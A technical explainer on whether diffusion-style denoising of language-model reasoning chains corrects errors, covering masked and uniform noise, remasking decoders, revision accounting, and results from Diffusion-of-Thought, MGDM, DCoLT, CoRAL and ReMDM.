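# Diffusion-style denoising of reasoning chains in language models, and whether revising earlier steps corrects errors

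## How text and reasoning chains can be denoised

Diffusion-style denoising generates text by starting with a corrupted sequence, usually a row of blanks, and using a neural network to clean it up over several passes. Most large language models are instead autoregressive, meaning they write left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and never change what they have written. A diffusion language model fills many positions at once and can use the text on both sides of a gap. Austin, Johnson and colleagues (2021) set out a general framework for text and other discrete data in *Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces*. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that was competitive with Meta's autoregressive Llama 3 model of the same size.

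Much of the appeal of diffusion is speed, since a network that fills several tokens per pass needs fewer passes. The case for using it on reasoning is that it might correct errors. Language models tend to solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps, but an error in one step can ruin the steps after it. A model that could rewrite an early step in light of a later one might recover where an autoregressive model cannot. Researchers have applied diffusion to single tokens, to whole chains at once (as in Diffusion-of-Thought, from 2024) and to entire reasoning steps, with a poor version of a step serving as the noise. Whether the rewriting fixes more errors than it introduces depends a good deal on how the noise and the decoding work.

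### Chains of thought and exposure bias

A chain of thought is the series of written intermediate steps that a language model produces before its final answer. Call the question q and the steps s₁ to sₙ, where the last step holds the answer. An autoregressive model gives the chain a probability that factors step by step, in the form that Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiffCoT*, use:

P(s₁, …, sₙ | q) = P(s₁ | q) × P(s₂ | q, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | q, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

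Each factor depends on everything to its left and nothing to its right, so step 1 cannot depend on step 2, which is generated later.

In training, the model learns to use this formula to predict each step of a correct solution from the correct steps before it, but in generation it has to continue from its own steps. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described how this made errors build up in the networks of the time. An early mistake became part of the input, which put the network in a state it had not encountered in training and led to more mistakes. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias, a name that is still used.

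Bengio and colleagues tried replacing some of the correct previous tokens with the network's own guesses during training. On image captioning, this raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap with captions written by people, from 28.8 to 30.6. Replacing them with random words gave 29.2, and training only on the network's own guesses gave 11.2. This is one old experiment on small networks, but it suggests that random corruption may be a poor substitute for the mistakes a model actually makes. The same concern applies to diffusion models, which train by undoing artificial corruption.

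*Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats exposure bias as a failure to generalise. A model with enough capacity could match the training distribution and would then have no mistakes to compound. The problem arises when an imperfect model continues from prefixes unlike those it trained on. If that is right, abandoning left-to-right order does not by itself remove the problem. Masked diffusion has its own version of it.

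Early errors in a reasoning chain can cause later ones, but models also recover from many of them, so it is not entirely clear how much early errors harm the final answer in practice. *FoE* (2026), a study of large reasoning models, links each mistake in a chain to the nearest earlier mistake that induced it, through reuse of a wrong value, assumption or rule. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), researchers placed a slightly altered, wrong conclusion at the start of a model's reasoning, and accuracy fell substantially. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) classifies what happens after an error as bypass, self-correction or propagation. Early errors propagated 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% for errors in the middle of the chain and 22.5% for late ones, so models bypassed or corrected about two thirds of early errors. Task difficulty mattered more than the error's position.

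*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) reports the opposite trend on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. Injecting a wrong number at step 2 cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 14.6%, while injecting one at the final step cut it by 51.7%. Part of that gap seems unavoidable, since an error in the final step leaves no later text in which to fix it. An autoregressive model sometimes recovers from an early error just by continuing to write, so in-place revision, which changes the earlier text itself, has to do better than that.

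### Corrupting and cleaning text

In image diffusion models, the forward process gradually adds random (Gaussian) noise to a picture until only noise remains. In the reverse process, a trained network removes the noise in small steps.

Tokens need a different kind of noise, because a word can't be slightly perturbed the way a pixel can. Austin and colleagues corrupt text by substituting tokens instead of adding numerical noise. At each forward step, every token has some probability of turning into another token, set by a table of transition probabilities. The table determines the kind of noise, and work on text has mostly used masking, which replaces tokens with a mask symbol, or uniform noise, which replaces them with random tokens.

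In masked diffusion a token either survives or turns into a mask, a special blank symbol, and a mask never turns back. LLaDA uses the simplest version. Let t run from 0 (clean text) to 1 (all blanks), let xᵢ be the clean token at position i, and let zᵢ be its corrupted counterpart. Then, independently at each position,

zᵢ = xᵢ with probability 1 − t
zᵢ = mask with probability t

The noise schedule sets how corrupted each position is at each pass. In LLaDA, the masking probability rises linearly with t and is the same for all positions, so at t = 0.25 a quarter of the tokens are masked on average. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) gives the general case, in which the masking probability can follow any curve that rises from 0 to 1.

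Training takes a real text, draws t at random, masks tokens accordingly, and has the network guess the missing tokens from the visible ones. The loss scores the guesses at masked positions only:

Loss = − E [ (1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | z) ], with the sum over masked positions i

Only a fraction t of the positions contribute to the loss, and the factor 1/t compensates for this. Nie and colleagues favour this loss because it is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so minimising it is a principled way to fit the data. The 1/t factor also gives each guess more weight when few tokens are missing. *dQwen3.5* (2026), which adapts an existing language model to diffusion, instead weights every masked token equally, which shifts training towards the heavily masked states that occur early in generation.

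Visible tokens contribute nothing to this loss, and during training they are always copied from the source text. The network therefore gets no practice at judging whether a visible token is right or at working from context that contains errors. At generation time, though, the visible tokens are its own earlier guesses. This is the same exposure bias as before, except that the possible errors are in the visible tokens rather than in a prefix.

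Uniform noise replaces a token with one drawn at random from the vocabulary, so a corrupted text is a row of ordinary tokens, some of them wrong but none marked as wrong. With masking, as Austin and colleagues note, corrupted tokens remain distinguishable from original ones. The ambiguity of uniform noise is useful for revision, however, because the network has to reconsider every position on every pass. *Uniform Diffusion Models Revisited* (Gourevitch, Janati and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference exactly. At a visible position, the ideal masked denoiser puts all its probability on the token already there, whereas the ideal denoiser for uniform noise combines the prediction from the surrounding text with the chance that noise produced the visible token.

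Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction*, combine masking and uniform noise in one formula. Each token stays unmasked with probability γ, and an unmasked token keeps its identity with probability ρ or is otherwise replaced by a randomly drawn token. Setting ρ = 1 gives pure masking, and setting γ = 1 gives pure uniform noise. Their model uses a mixture of the two and can replace wrong visible tokens directly. In a news text shown in the paper, "the Lions haveulhu a report" becomes "the Lions have received a report" from one pass to the next, and "an COMM" becomes "an email".

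Uniform noise makes in-place revision possible, but it trains the network more on random tokens than on plausible mistakes. The formula of Gourevitch and colleagues multiplies the weight of the token already in place by 1 + Kα/(1 − α) before comparing it with the alternatives, where α is the share of tokens that survive the noise and K is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and half the text surviving, the multiplier is 50,001. A stray "COMM" has so little support from its context that it still gets replaced, but a plausible mistake, such as 26 where the correct product is 24, can have enough support to stay.

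Most large diffusion language models use masks despite their limits. Gourevitch and colleagues attribute this to better perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, at large vocabulary sizes. In their experiments, a reworked form of uniform diffusion matched or beat masked diffusion, which suggests that the gap depends less on the type of noise than on how researchers set up the network's prediction and the sampling. So designers don't have to accept those limits, although the best-known open models have them.

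### Three passes over one chain

Generation starts from a sequence of masks and reverses the corruption. When the noise level drops from t to s, LLaDA's reverse rule never changes a visible token. A masked position stays masked with probability s/t, and otherwise receives a token drawn from the network's prediction.

In practice, decoders usually choose which positions to fill by confidence-based unmasking rather than at random. In one forward pass (one run of the network), the network predicts all the masked positions, and the decoder commits the predictions with the highest probability. Later passes treat committed predictions as fixed.

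In an invented example, Maria buys four boxes of six pens and gives away five, and the model must work out how many are left. If the chain of thought has twelve tokens, counting full stops, and the decoder makes three passes, LLaDA's schedule commits four tokens per pass.

| | A sound run | A run with a slip at pass 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| After pass 1 | 6 × 4 = ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ | 6 × 4 = ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ ▢ |
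| After pass 2 | 6 × 4 = 24 . ▢ − 5 ▢ ▢ ▢ | 6 × 4 = 26 . ▢ − 5 ▢ ▢ ▢ |
| After pass 3 | 6 × 4 = 24 . 24 − 5 = 19 . | 6 × 4 = 26 . 26 − 5 = 21 . |

In pass 1, the network predicts all twelve tokens. The decoder keeps the four that follow most directly from the question and resets the other eight to blanks. In the run with the error, the network gives 26 slightly more probability than 24 in pass 2, and the decoder commits 26. Pass 3 then subtracts correctly from the wrong number. By then 6, ×, 4 and 26 are all in the input, so the information needed to catch the mistake is available, but the mistake remains because the decoder discards whatever the network outputs at positions that are already filled.

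Nie and colleagues call their version of this rule "low-confidence remasking", a name that can mislead. Their algorithm sets the confidence of every already visible token to 1, so it can mask only the guesses made in the current pass. Turning a committed token back into a mask, so that the model must predict it again, requires an extra mechanism in the decoder.

A decoder need not commit a fixed number of positions per pass. Fast-dLLM, a decoder that Frković and colleagues use as their baseline, commits every position where the confidence of the best guess clears a preset threshold, such as 0.9. If no guess clears it, the decoder commits the most confident one anyway, which guarantees progress but sometimes makes a guess below the threshold permanent.

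Many decoders add block decoding, which splits the output into blocks, denoises them one at a time from left to right, and freezes each block when it is full. A 256-token output with the common block length of 32 tokens has eight blocks. Frković and colleagues explain that blocks stay short because, over longer stretches, the network's confidence in the end-of-text token becomes unreliable and the decoder fills positions in a bad order. For a chain of thought, short blocks bring back much of the limitation of autoregressive decoding, because the decoder can no longer revise step 1 once it closes the block that holds it.

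Unlike autoregressive models, masked diffusion language models can change their guess for a position from pass to pass while it is still masked. Once they commit to a token, it stays fixed and serves as context for all the remaining predictions. *Finish First, Perfect Later* (Tian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes as incomplete the common claim that diffusion language models have built-in error correction because they predict each position repeatedly. The sampling rule in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) likewise copies any unmasked token unchanged. Frković and colleagues trace the limitation to the forward process. Masks are the only corruption in training, so a visible token is by definition clean and the reverse process leaves it unchanged.

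### What would count as correction

Changing a committed token or a finished step is easy enough to arrange. The harder requirement is that the changes do more good than harm. Suppose a reasoning step is right with probability p before revision. Let revision repair a share r of the wrong steps and break a share b of the right ones. The new accuracy is

p′ = p + (1 − p)r − pb

so revision helps only if

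b < r(1 − p)/p

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, stresses that this is an accounting identity, exact for any set of items scored by the same rule before and after revision. Reitich also explains that the condition tightens as accuracy rises, so that the repair rate must exceed three times the break rate at 75% accuracy and nineteen times at 95%.

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.3, 950 of every 1,000 steps start out correct, and revision repairs 15 of the 50 wrong ones. Accuracy falls if revision spoils more than 15 of the correct steps, so the break-even value of b is about 1.6%. A method that spoils one correct step in fifty would therefore lower accuracy even though it repairs 30% of the errors.

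Small differences in step accuracy compound along a chain. If each of six steps is independently right with probability 0.95, all six are right in 73.5% of chains. If revision fixes 30% of wrong steps (r = 0.3) and breaks 0.5% of right ones (b = 0.5%), step accuracy rises to about 96.0% and the share of fully correct chains to about 78.4%. With the same repair rate but b = 3%, that share falls to about 67.5%.

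The formula's assumption that errors are independent is a simplification. Later steps reuse earlier values, so errors cluster, and for a given accuracy per step, clustering leaves more chains entirely correct than the formula predicts. Reuse also means that correcting one step may not fix the chain. In the pen problem, changing 26 to 24 leaves the chain wrong until the 26 and the 21 in the second step are also corrected. Likewise, introducing an error in an early step can make several later steps wrong.

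Measured rates show how much starting accuracy matters. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to answer questions and then reconsider with no new information. The models were mostly autoregressive and revised whole answers, so the results illustrate the formula but are only weak evidence about denoising. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, both repaired 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model started at 17.4% accuracy and gained 25.5 points, despite breaking 19.1% of its right answers. The larger model started at about 89% and lost 1.1 points because it broke 5.4% of its right answers, above the break-even rate of about 4.2%. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ and 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

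A net change in accuracy does not show how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks correct ones. Reitich reworks an older result in which GPT-4 fell from 191 to 183 correct answers out of 200 after one round of self-correction. The model could have fixed none of its 9 wrong answers and broken 8 correct ones, or fixed all 9 and broken 17. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to compare each item before and after revision and count both kinds of change. For reasoning chains, this means scoring individual steps as well as final answers.

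Denoising also revises more than once. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the repair rate r and the break rate b stay constant across rounds, accuracy converges to r/(r + b), whatever its starting value. Constant rates are a strong assumption for a diffusion model, whose context changes on every pass, but the limit is a useful guide to whether extra passes can help. With r = 30%, the limit is 98.4% if b = 0.5% and 90.9% if b = 3%. In the second case, a model that starts at 95% gets worse with every pass.

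## Denoising a whole chain of thought at once

Diffusion reached written reasoning in February 2024, when Ye, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion language models to produce a solution's steps and answer together (*Diffusion of Thought*). Their method, Diffusion-of-Thought, starts with the question followed by noise where the reasoning will go. Each pass denoises all the steps in parallel, so a rough version of step 3 can influence step 1.

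The question stays fixed throughout, and noise is added only to the reasoning. A method that instead used gradient signals to steer the output towards the question solved 0.5% of the test problems, compared with 32.6% when the question stayed fixed. It failed because the network had to reconstruct the question as well and got details wrong. In one example, "Two trains leave San Rafael" became "Three trains leave San Juan", and the solution then multiplied by three.

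Ye and colleagues adapted two kinds of base model. SEDD, with 170 or 424 million parameters, corrupts tokens by substitution, as described above. Plaid, with 1.3 billion, adds Gaussian noise to the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a network. If z₀ is the embedding of the correct token, its noisy version is

z = √(1 − σ²) × z₀ + σ × ε

where ε is a random vector and σ rises from near 0 (clean) to near 1 (pure noise). On each pass the network estimates z₀ at every position of the reasoning, and the sampler moves part of the way towards that estimate. It turns the vectors back into tokens only at the end. So Plaid never commits to a token along the way, and a number that appears in an early pass can still change in a late one.

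A second version, multi-pass Diffusion-of-Thought, finishes one step at a time. It denoises s₁ given the question q, appends the finished s₁ to the question, denoises s₂ given both, and continues until it produces an end marker. Each step builds on noise-free earlier steps, but, as in block decoding, step 1 is fixed before the model starts step 2. Later work tries to keep this order while still allowing revision by using causal noise schedules, in which later steps are noisier than earlier ones in the same pass.

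### Training on faulty drafts

To reduce exposure bias, Ye and colleagues adapted scheduled sampling, the 2015 method of training a network on its own guesses, to diffusion:

1. Add heavy noise to a correct chain.
2. Run the network on the result to get a guess at the clean chain, mistakes included.
3. Add lighter noise to that guess.
4. Run the network again, and score its output against the correct chain.

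In the pen problem, step 2 might yield 6 × 4 = 26. The network then has to produce 24 from a noisy copy of its own 26, which is much closer to generation than recovering 24 from a noisy 24. Its input also includes the text on both sides of the mistake, which was not true of the recurrent networks of 2015. Ye and colleagues used at most 5% of training examples in this form because a higher share hindered training.

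The other technique, coupled sampling, is for the multi-pass version, which trains on correct earlier steps but has to rely on its own when generating. With a probability of 1%, training adds noise to the previous step as well as the current one, so the network learns to predict s₂ from a noisy s₁. Because this noise is artificial, the network gets little practice with an s₁ that is plausible but wrong.

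Ye and colleagues tested scheduled sampling and coupled sampling with Plaid on GSM8K. Without scheduled sampling, accuracy fell from 32.6% to 31.2%, and without coupled sampling the multi-pass version fell from 37.7% to 35.5%. On the test set of 1,319 problems, those are losses of about 18 and 29 problems. Ye and colleagues say they confirmed that their results were significant over repeated runs, but two independent models could differ by this much just because of which questions were in the test set. The ablation also measures only final accuracy, so it can't show whether the trained model repaired more errors or made fewer.

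### What the 2024 results show

A small model trained from scratch with Diffusion-of-Thought got every answer right when multiplying four- and five-digit numbers. It used a single denoising pass and ran up to 27 times faster than GPT2 with chain of thought, which got almost every answer right. This is a good result for parallel generation, but it doesn't show whether revision corrects errors, because a model has no chance to revise its steps in a single pass.

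School maths was harder. The training data is an augmented version of GSM8K with solutions reduced to short equations, an average of 2.7 steps per solution. The table shows percent accuracy on the original GSM8K test set.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 124 million | 13.3 | 39.0 |
| GPT2-medium | 355 million | 17.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT2-large | 774 million | 12.7 | 44.8 |
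| Plaid | 1.3 billion | 12.4 | 32.6 |
| SEDD-small | 170 million | 29.1 | 45.3 |
| SEDD-medium | 424 million | – | 53.5 |
| Diffusion model trained from scratch | – | – | 4.6 |

SEDD-medium beat the similar-sized GPT2-medium by almost 10 points. Some of that lead probably comes from the base model and its training, because SEDD-small already beat GPT2-small by 15.8 points without any reasoning steps, and by only 6.3 points with them. Plaid, which never fixes a token in place during denoising, did worse than the much smaller GPT2-small. The model trained from scratch reached only 4.6%, so the results depended heavily on pretraining. These models were small even at the time, and the larger autoregressive models Llama 7B and Mistral 7B reached 59.0% and 68.8% when fine-tuned on the same data.

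Accuracy by number of passes is more informative about revision. Multi-pass Plaid scored 18.2% with one pass, 35.9% with two, and 37.7% with 64, and 128 passes brought no further gain. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the second pass. The accuracy figures don't show whether the network changed very little after that or whether its corrections and new errors roughly cancelled out.

### Correction, or fitting a step to its answer?

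The direct evidence for self-correction is three worked examples from Plaid, each with eight passes. In the first, all the steps were correct after one pass and only the final answer changed, from 43 to 3. In the second, the model corrected wrong calculations such as 43 × 3 = 123 over the next two passes.

In the third example, Freda makes 32 ounces of sauce from tomatoes that lose half their volume when cooked. If each 16-ounce can holds three tomatoes, how many did she use? The answer is 12, since she needed 64 ounces of tomatoes, or four cans. Plaid's first two passes produced mostly garbled symbols, and the next three went as follows.

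| Pass | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 / 16 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 × 3 = 24 | 18 |
| 4 | 32 / 16 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 / 16 = 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 12 |

At pass 4 the answer is already right, but step 2 is false. Ye and colleagues take the change at pass 5 as evidence that later thoughts can help fix earlier ones.

The correction can also be read less favourably. The equation 2 × 3 = 4 has two obvious repairs. Changing the 4 to 6 would have contradicted step 3 and the answer, while changing the 3 to 2 left everything after it unchanged. The network made the change that fitted the conclusion. This turned out well because 12 is correct and the problem calls for doubling, as the tomatoes lose half their volume. If the answer had settled on a wrong number, the same tendency could have produced a chain of true equations leading to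 it.

Another of the paper's examples contains a chain like this. A kennel has three German Shepherds that eat 5 kilograms a day each and two bulldogs that eat 3, and the question is how much they eat in a week. The single-pass version wrote 3 × 5 = 15, 7 × 3 = 21 and 15 + 21 = 36. The correct answer is 147. Every equation is true, but the second multiplies the number of days by the bulldogs' ration. Because the arithmetic is consistent, a denoiser that relies on consistency among the steps is unlikely to change it. The multi-pass version, which can't revise finished steps, got this one right.

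Three selected cases, all successful, can't show how often denoising fixes errors or how often it introduces them. Ye and colleagues also observed that predictions tend to stop changing once the answer looks complete, which suggests that denoising can correct an error only early in the process.

### Puzzles that need planning

Diffusion helps most clearly on puzzles where an early choice depends on a distant goal. In Countdown, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, one can reach 14 from 97, 38, 3 and 17 by computing 97 − 38 = 59, 59 − 17 = 42 and 42 / 3 = 14. The reason to subtract 38 from 97 becomes clear only at the final division.

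*Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the advantage to training. An autoregressive model has to predict the first choice using only the text before it, which makes some tokens much harder to learn than others. A masked diffusion model trains on the same token with many different parts of the solution visible, and some of those parts make the token easy to predict. In a synthetic path-finding task with 50,000 examples, the diffusion model was perfect, while an autoregressive model of the same size did barely better than guessing wherever the right move required looking more than one node ahead. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter autoregressive model also solved the task, so left-to-right generation could work here, but inefficiently.

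The diffusion model MGDM gives more weight in training to tokens with a high loss. With 85 million parameters, it solved 91.5% of four-number Countdown problems, compared with 45.8% for an autoregressive model of the same size. On Sudoku, a 6-million-parameter version solved every test puzzle, while the fine-tuned autoregressive LLaMA 13B solved 32.9%. MGDM also did better on Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to find true/false values that make a formula true, and its lead grew with the number of variables.

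Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and the target 87, the autoregressive model wrote 51 − 40 = 11, 16 × 4 = 64 and then 11 + 64 = 87, although the last sum is 75. Such calculation errors appeared in 0.2% of first equations, 7.2% of second ones and 48.9% of third ones. Ye, Gao and colleagues call this the "regretful compromise". The early equations had made the target unreachable and the model could not revise them, so it wrote a false last equation to match the target. In the tomato-sauce case, by contrast, a denoiser adjusted an earlier step to suit the conclusion.

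MGDM solved 75% of four-number problems with a single pass, so most of its lead over the autoregressive model came from predicting the whole solution jointly. Further passes added about 16 points on these problems and 34 on five-number problems, where accuracy rose from 12.7% to 46.6%. Some of that gain may have come from revision, because MGDM's decoder can turn visible tokens back into masks. But extra passes also let the decoder fill in easy tokens first and use them as context for harder ones, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two effects.

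*Breaking Diffusion* (Yu, Byun and colleagues, October 2026) trains a network with uniform noise and lets it rewrite a complete draft many times. Each round adds some noise to the best draft so far, replaces every token with the network's top guess over three passes, and uses a fourth pass to score the new draft. The new draft replaces the previous best only if it scores better.

The scoring corrects for the bias towards the token already in place, the multiplier of 1 + Kα/(1 − α) from the formula for uniform noise. Call this multiplier κ, and let d be the probability that the network gives to the draft's own token. The support from the rest of the text is then

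d / (d + κ(1 − d))

Suppose the network gives a token odds of 2 to 1, so d = 2/3, and κ is 10. The formula gives 1/6, which means the context favours something else by 5 to 1. A draft's score, called its cavity energy, is the sum of the negative logarithms of its tokens' corrected probabilities, so lower is better. In a draft containing 2 + 3 = 6, the correction should give the 6 a low probability, while the uncorrected probability might be high enough to hide the error.

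With 6 million parameters, the model solved 87.6% of four-number and 44.4% of five-number Countdown problems, and 93.9% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard puzzles. Yu and colleagues also changed the acceptance rule while keeping the computing budget the same, with these results in percent:

| Rule | Countdown, 4 numbers | Countdown, 5 numbers | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every revision | 82.9 | 24.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
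| Restart from noise each round, keep the best draft | 85.3 | 30.6 | 77.0 | 66.2 |
| Revise the best draft, keep only improvements | 87.6 | 44.4 | 93.9 | 73.0 |

On Countdown and Sudoku, accepting every revision left accuracy close to its level after the first round, as one would expect if repairs and new errors nearly balance. Filtering the revisions beat both accepting them all and starting fresh each time, so the old draft was worth improving. This is the best evidence from puzzles that revision itself helps, but the benefit depends on a good way to reject bad revisions. The score used for filtering measures how well the parts of a draft support one another, and Yu and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee correctness.

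The lead over earlier models is less certain than the comparison among the three rules. Yu and colleagues reported 5.8% for MGDM on five-number Countdown with 6 million parameters, but Ye, Gao and colleagues had reported 27.0% at that size and 46.6% with 85 million parameters.

### From small puzzle solvers to general models

LLaDA and its successors brought this way of generating to general-purpose models. In fine-tuning, Nie and colleagues mask only the response and leave the prompt intact, just as Diffusion-of-Thought keeps the question fixed and adds noise to the reasoning. The chain of thought is part of the response, so the model needs no special design for reasoning steps.

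Training LLaDA from scratch took 2.3 trillion tokens. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead started from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model, and converted it to masked diffusion with a further 580 billion tokens. Dream scored 77.2% on GSM8K, compared with 70.9% for LLaDA, and 69.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 71.9% for Qwen2.5.

Dream inherited Qwen2.5's weights, so comparing the two shows fairly directly what the conversion changed. Dream scored 16.0% to Qwen2.5's 6.2% on Countdown, 81.0% to 21.0% on Sudoku, and 17.8% to 3.6% on trip planning, where the task is to find an itinerary that fits the available flights. LLaDA also beat Qwen2.5 on Countdown, with 13.2%, and on Sudoku, with 46.0%. The pattern from the small models therefore held at a thousand times the size, although the low Countdown scores show that general models without special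 training remained far behind dedicated solvers. Both Dream and LLaDA keep committed tokens fixed by default, so their planning advantage is evidence for the value of generating tokens in a flexible order and using context from both sides, and has little or nothing to do with rewriting finished text.

*LaDiR* (2025) also combines the two approaches, but with latent diffusion, which denoises compressed representations of reasoning instead of tokens. On four-number Countdown, its first attempts were right over 20% more often than those of a fine-tuned LLaDA.

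### Rewarding each denoising pass

Diffusion-of-Thought was trained on worked solutions. *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DCoLT, which instead uses reinforcement learning, adjusting the model according to a reward. In DCoLT, the chain of thought is the sequence of half-finished texts that the denoising passes produce. Each pass counts as one action, and the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

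For LLaDA, a pass involves two decisions, and its probability is the product of the two:

P(pass) = P(choice of positions to fill) × P(tokens put in those positions)

A small added module gives every masked position a score h and draws positions one at a time without replacement, with probabilities proportional to eʰ. If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of going first. The model then generates a group of answers to the same question, and training compares each reward with the group's average:

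A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of four answers are right, A is +1 for those and −1 for the others. Training raises the probability of every pass in a successful run and lowers it for every pass in a failed run. A pass that introduced an error therefore gets the same reward as the pass that worked around it, as long as the final answer is right.

DCoLT raised LLaDA 8B's accuracy from 78.3% to 88.1% on GSM8K and from 38.9% to 44.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On two programming tests, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 59.1% on HumanEval and from 40.2% to 51.6% on MBPP. An earlier reinforcement learning method that treated only the finished response as the action had reached 81.9% on GSM8K. Applied to SEDD, DCoLT scored 57.0% on GSM8K and 96.2% on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, compared with 53.5% and 79.4% for Diffusion-of-Thought.

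These gains don't seem to come from self-correction, because the added module chooses only among positions that are still masked and the decoder never changes a committed token. The main LLaDA results also use blocks of eight tokens and 256 passes for 256 tokens, so the decoder commits one token per pass and freezes a block every eight passes, which is close to writing left to right.

DCoLT seems to learn when to commit to a guess. In a test with 64 passes, training only the scoring module, with LLaDA's weights frozen, raised GSM8K accuracy from 47.27% to 69.24%. Training both raised it to 81.06%. On Sudoku, the trained SEDD filled in cells that follow directly from the given digits before it attempted the harder ones, whereas the version without reinforcement learning showed almost no such order. In the examples Huang and colleagues show, the network's guess for a hard cell starts out wrong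 and becomes right as neighbouring cells fill up, while the cell is still masked. In a maths example, a low score holds back a wrong 3 until the guess has changed to 0. In these examples, the guesses change before they are committed. The method prevents errors that a plain decoder would have made permanent, but it leaves open whether the model could repair an error after committing it.

In October 2026, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sequentiality Bottleneck*, added an autoregressive model to this recipe. Their system, CoRAL, works on questions that may include images. A diffusion model drafts several reasoning plans in parallel, and an autoregressive model reads them all, picks one and writes the answer. The training loss for the planner combines the ordinary denoising loss with a reward term:

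Loss = denoising loss − λ × E[ (R − b) × Σ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, q) ]

Here R is 1 for a correct result, b is a baseline, λ sets the weight of the reward, and the sum runs over all the denoising passes. This is close to DCoLT's idea, with the denoising loss kept to hold the model near its training data.

CoRAL solved 31% of the trip-planning problems, compared with 21% for the original diffusion model alone and 12% for the autoregressive model alone. The reward-trained planner alone solved 26%, so splitting the work between two models added about 5 points. Without the reward term in the planner's training, CoRAL solved 25%, and swapping the roles so that the autoregressive model planned and the diffusion model answered lowered this to 20%. Choosing among several drafts plays a role in CoRAL similar to that of the energy score in Yu and colleagues' puzzle solver, but CoRAL selects a plan once and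 does not go back to improve it.

Cai and colleagues also prove that a planner that only fills in masks can exactly reproduce the work of one that may change any of P positions on each of T passes. It can do this with T × P positions by writing each new draft into a fresh block and leaving the old drafts in place. By this argument, in-place revision saves space but doesn't let a model compute anything it couldn't compute by writing the corrected version afterwards.

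## Reopening finished tokens while decoding

Remasking lets a decoder change a committed token without retraining. The network only has to fill a blank, as it did in training, so in principle this works with any masked diffusion model.

A decoder of this kind needs a way to detect suspicious tokens, a way to replace or erase them, and a rule for when to predict them again. In the pen problem, it has to flag the 26 in 6 × 4 = 26. It can then overwrite the 26 with 24 immediately, or blank it and fill in more of the chain before predicting it again. Published methods differ mainly in how they detect errors.

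### Remasking on a schedule

The simplest detector is chance. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, introduced ReMDM, a sampler that remasks each visible token with a small probability σ on every pass. Suppose a share α of the tokens is visible before a pass and the noise schedule calls for a larger share α′ after it. Remasking removes some visible tokens, so the sampler has to fill extra masks to stay on schedule. It fills each masked position with probability

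(α′ − (1 − σ)α) / (1 − α)

If α = 0.5, α′ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, the sampler fills 30% of the masks instead of the usual 20%. This keeps the expected number of visible tokens at each noise level the same as in ordinary masked diffusion, so ReMDM can run on a network trained without it. Wang, Schiff and colleagues also derived a training loss for ReMDM, but it only reweights the usual one, and models trained with either loss predicted text about equally well.

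The sampler can limit remasking to part of the run. In the version that worked best for long texts, it first writes a draft without remasking, then holds the share of visible tokens at 90% for a long middle phase, and finally fills in the remaining masks. During the middle phase σ is 0.02, so each pass remasks 1.8% of all tokens and fills 18% of the masks. This is meant to correct wrong tokens, because 90% of the text is there to guide the prediction, and to leave right tokens unchanged or replace them with something equally good. Another variant is more likely to remask tokens that had a low probability when the sampler chose them.

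The gains were large on free text generation. Wang, Schiff and colleagues used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated texts as a group resemble human ones. Ordinary masked diffusion scored 0.042 with 1,024 passes and 0.035 with 4,096 on texts of 1,024 tokens, so extra passes did not help. ReMDM went from 0.403 to 0.656 over the same range, and an autoregressive model with the same architecture scored 0.760. The researchers avoided perplexity because remasking could push it as low as 1.5 with texts that only repeated the word "love". Repeated revision moves a text towards one to which the network assigns high probability, but that text can still be bad or wrong.

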